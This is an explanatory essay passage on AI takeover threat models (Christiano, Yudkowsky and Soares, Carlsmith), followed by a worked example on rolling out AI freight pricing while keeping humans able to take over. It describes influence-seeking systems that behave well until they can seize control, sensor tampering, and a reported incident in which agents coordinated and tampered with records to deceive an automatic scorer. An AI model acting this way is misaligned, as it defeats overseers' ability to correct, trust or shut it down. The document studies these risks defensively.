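OpenAI could stop its agents because people still controlled the computers and did not depend on the agents' work. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considers what would happen without those advantages. He suggests that training may produce some systems that seek influence and behave well as long as that is the best way to gain it. Because such systems perform well, companies and governments would keep giving them more work. Eventually society would be unable to recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems stop working properly at the same time.

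The failure might begin with a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack. A few systems would fail, which would put others in conditions that were absent from their training, and those would fail too. Systems that sought influence would then have more to gain from the breakdown than from continuing to cooperate. Earlier tests would have been accurate, because the systems had a reason to cooperate at the time.

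One objection is that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they would try to prevent one. Another is that they may be unable to coordinate. All the world's leaders could in theory launch coups on the same day, but nobody expects this because they have no way to coordinate it. The reply is that such a failure need not be coordinated, just as many military commanders in China's warlord era seized power separately as central authority broke down. Christiano wrote under the post that he thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. His argument is about one way that growing dependence could make a recoverable failure permanent, not about how likely that is.

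Christiano has since described how people could lose the ability to reverse AI deployment. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he points out that people currently have to understand an AI system quite well to put it to use, but that AI may take over this work too. People would then know less about each new system while the number of systems grew. He told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop them from reversing the change. In this account, each deployment can be small and pass its own review while the total grows beyond what anyone could undo.

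### Can tests on weak systems show what a powerful one will do?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody may be able to correct a serious fault in an AI system once the system could take control from people. Developers can find and correct faults in weaker systems, but the methods they develop that way have to work the first time on a system that could take control. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach once it has left.

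The argument can be put in terms of probability. Suppose a developer is unsure whether a system is safe or is only behaving well until it has more power. After a number of passed tests,

$$\frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{safe})}\Big|_{\text{after}}=\frac{P(\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{safe})}\Big|_{\text{before}}\times\frac{P(\text{pass all}\mid\text{dangerous})}{P(\text{pass all}\mid\text{safe})}$$

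Suppose a safe system always passes its tests. If a dangerous system would also pass every test, even a million clean tests don't change the odds that the system is dangerous. If a dangerous system would fail one test in 1,000 on average, 3,000 clean tests reduce those odds to about a twentieth of what they were. The dispute is largely about whether a dangerous system would fail in this way while people could still stop it.

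OpenAI supported gradual deployment in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), arguing that releasing steadily more powerful systems gives people time to learn from mistakes while less is at stake. In the discussion under his 2019 post, Christiano wrote that a system would probably go through intermediate stages before it could tamper with the sensors people use to watch it, and that a weaker AI could notice signs of this. He expected this protection to fail eventually, but quite late. In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman thought that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI.

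This case holds only if each new system is similar enough to the last for the lessons to carry over, faults appear before they become irreversible, and companies respond to them even when a competitor does not. Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that at least one of these conditions fails, that people will build a system able to take control, and that its aims will probably lead it to do so. If people never give any system that much power, their argument about the first attempt does not apply, although other risks remain.

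In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines whether there has to be a first attempt of this kind. He separates four situations in which AI could take control. In the first two, one system might be able to do it alone, or several might by coordinating. In the other two, many systems might do it without coordinating if they all sought power, either within a short period or over a long one.

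He thinks people could plausibly avoid ever creating a system that could take over alone, and should try to. Avoiding the other situations is harder if companies use highly capable agents throughout the economy, because the danger then depends on how many agents there are and how similar they are. Limiting what each agent can do helps less when thousands of copies might all misbehave for the same reason. Limits on individual systems are enough only if the agents cannot coordinate and their failures are not strongly correlated.

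The July attack is relevant to this assumption because agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate did coordinate. It also gives some support for gradual deployment, since the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and people could study the failure afterwards. But METR reports that in the cases it saw, the agents tampered with records to deceive an automatic scorer, not people. The attack is therefore weak evidence about how often a system would make a mistake that exposed it if it were trying to hide from people until it had more power.

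### Setting freight prices nationwide after a 2 per cent pilot

Reviewers can assess a plan to use AI across an economy without settling this dispute. They can ask what each test has shown and how much harm could come from a failure that the tests did not cover. Suppose a country moves 500,000 lorry loads a day. For 180 days, its transport ministry has let an AI system set the price offered to hauliers for 10,000 loads a day, or 2 per cent of the total. Prices fell by 6 per cent on average, and the system made no absurd offers. The ministry now wants the system to price every load.

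The pilot covered 1.8 million loads without an absurd price. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as one in 600,000, which would mean about 300 absurd prices a year nationwide. The ministry can easily check many more prices by running the system on records of past loads. It should also set a minimum and maximum price for each route to limit the cost of any error the tests miss.

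**Failing everywhere at once.** Suppose the country's dispatchers can price and book 25,000 loads a day by hand on top of their normal work. If the AI failed for a day during the pilot, they could handle all 10,000 loads that same day, but after a day-long nationwide failure they would need 20 days to clear the backlog. The ministry can test the pilot system by removing a fuel price or marking a port as closed, then counting how many loads fail together. These tests can't cover every possible failure, so the system should handle no more loads than the dispatchers could take over, which is currently 25,000 a day, or 5 per cent of the country's loads.

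**Reacting to its own prices.** Suppose that when yesterday's average price was 10 per cent above normal, the AI offers 12 per cent above normal today to be sure of finding lorries, while human dispatchers hold out and offer only 5 per cent more. If $x$ is how far the average price is above normal and the AI prices a share $s$ of the loads, then

$$x_{\text{tomorrow}}=\big[1.2s+0.5(1-s)\big]\,x_{\text{today}}=(0.5+0.7s)\,x_{\text{today}}$$

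| Share of loads priced by the AI | What is left of a price rise after one day | What happens to the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 51% | Halves in a day |
| 25% | 68% | Halves in 2 days |
| 50% | 85% | Halves in 4 days |
| 65% | 96% | Halves in 15 days |
| 71% | 100% | Stays about the same |
| 100% | 120% | Doubles in 4 days |

During the pilot, price rises fade almost as quickly as they would without the AI. The ministry can still measure the figure of 1.2 by feeding the system a false report of higher prices and recording what it would offer. It can check the rest of the calculation by increasing the share in steps and timing how long price rises take to fade at each step. Hauliers may start using agents too, which would change both numbers, so the ministry would need to repeat the measurement. A daily limit on how far the AI can raise prices would contain a spiral that the measurements had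 not predicted.

**Using up the cheap return trips.** Lorries often drive home empty after a delivery, and their owners will carry a load on the way back for less. Suppose 8,000 of the pilot's 10,000 daily loads travelled on such trips and saved 7.5 per cent each, giving the average saving of 6 per cent. If the whole country has only 40,000 suitable empty trips a day, they can carry at most 8 per cent of all loads, and full coverage would save an average of at most 0.6 per cent. The ministry can check this limit by counting suitable empty trips. It should also check whether other customers would have used the same lorries. If so, the pilot moved savings from one customer to another. Regional trials covering different shares of loads would help only if few lorries crossed between the regions.

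**Losing the people who could take over.** The pilot was easy to reverse because human dispatchers still handled 98 per cent of loads. After full adoption, companies would probably lay off most of them. If the remaining dispatchers could book only 5,000 loads a day by hand, they would need 100 days to clear the backlog from a one-day failure. Switching the AI off for a day in one region, at every stage of the expansion, would show whether people can still do the work. The ministry would also have to pay enough dispatchers to stay, and make sure the system could not control its own price limits or shutdown.

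The reviewer should therefore reject the nationwide plan and offer 5 per cent now, rising to 10 per cent if the ministry trains enough dispatchers to handle 50,000 loads a day. At 10 per cent, the system could use all 40,000 cheap trips. Extending it to the other 90 per cent of loads would save nothing more from those trips, but would raise the system's share of loads above the critical level for the price feedback and leave the country without a way to move its goods if the system failed.
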